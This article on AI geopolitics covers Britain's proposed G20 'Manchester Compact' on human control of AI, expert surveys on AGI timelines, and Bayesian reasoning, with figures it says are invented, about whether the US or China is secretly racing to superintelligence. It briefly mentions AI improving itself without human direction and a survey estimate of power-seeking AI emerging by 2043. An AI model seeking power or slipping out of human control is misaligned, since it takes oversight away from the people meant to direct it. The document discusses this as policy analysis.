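On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

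The G20 includes both the United States and China. Xi had already used almost the same words about human control, so China could probably accept the principle. Trump's opposition to global rules is a bigger obstacle, and either country would find independent checks harder to accept than a principle. In 2023 both countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, but it included no inspections. Britain has been selective too, joining the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

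### Surveys and forecasts

Expert surveys offer more evidence about AI's abilities than about the likelihood of war between states. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, so that estimate looks dated. Forty percent of the researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043.

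In late 2024 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 357 strategists and forecasters, and about 40 percent expected another world war by 2035. The question was not about a war over AI. The 40 percent is also the share of respondents who expected a war, which can differ from the group's average estimate of its likelihood. If two-fifths of them thought the chance was 51 percent and the rest thought it was 10 percent, the average would be about 26 percent.

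A useful forecast would need a precise question, such as whether any government will openly attack another country's data centre before 2030 to delay a frontier model. Otherwise, forecasters could disagree about whether a war over Taiwan, with its chip factories, counted as a war over AI.

### How much statements reveal

Actions that require a government to give something up are usually better evidence of its intentions than speeches. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is secretly racing to superintelligence. Suppose also that China would publicly call for cooperation with 80 percent probability if it were racing and 95 percent if it weren't. Hearing such a call should lower the analyst's estimate only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

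Turning away good chips is more informative. If China had a 10 percent chance of refusing most of Nvidia's H200s when racing and a 40 percent chance when not racing, the refusal should lower the estimated probability that it is racing from 30 percent to about 10 percent. These probabilities are invented, and the 10 and 40 percent figures are open to argument, because a government preparing for a long race might refuse foreign chips to build up its own industry.

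Official documents can also lag behind events or leave out the most important ones. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Chinese AI companies still publish papers and release model weights, which is some evidence against a secret national project. If several of the leading ones stopped at once, American officials would have reason to worry, though the companies might only be protecting their profits.

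Chinese officials can apply the same test to the United States. They would find companies keeping their strongest models private, and Anthropic and OpenAI withholding research on code-breaking after consulting the government. The companies have good reasons for this secrecy, but Beijing cannot easily verify those reasons.
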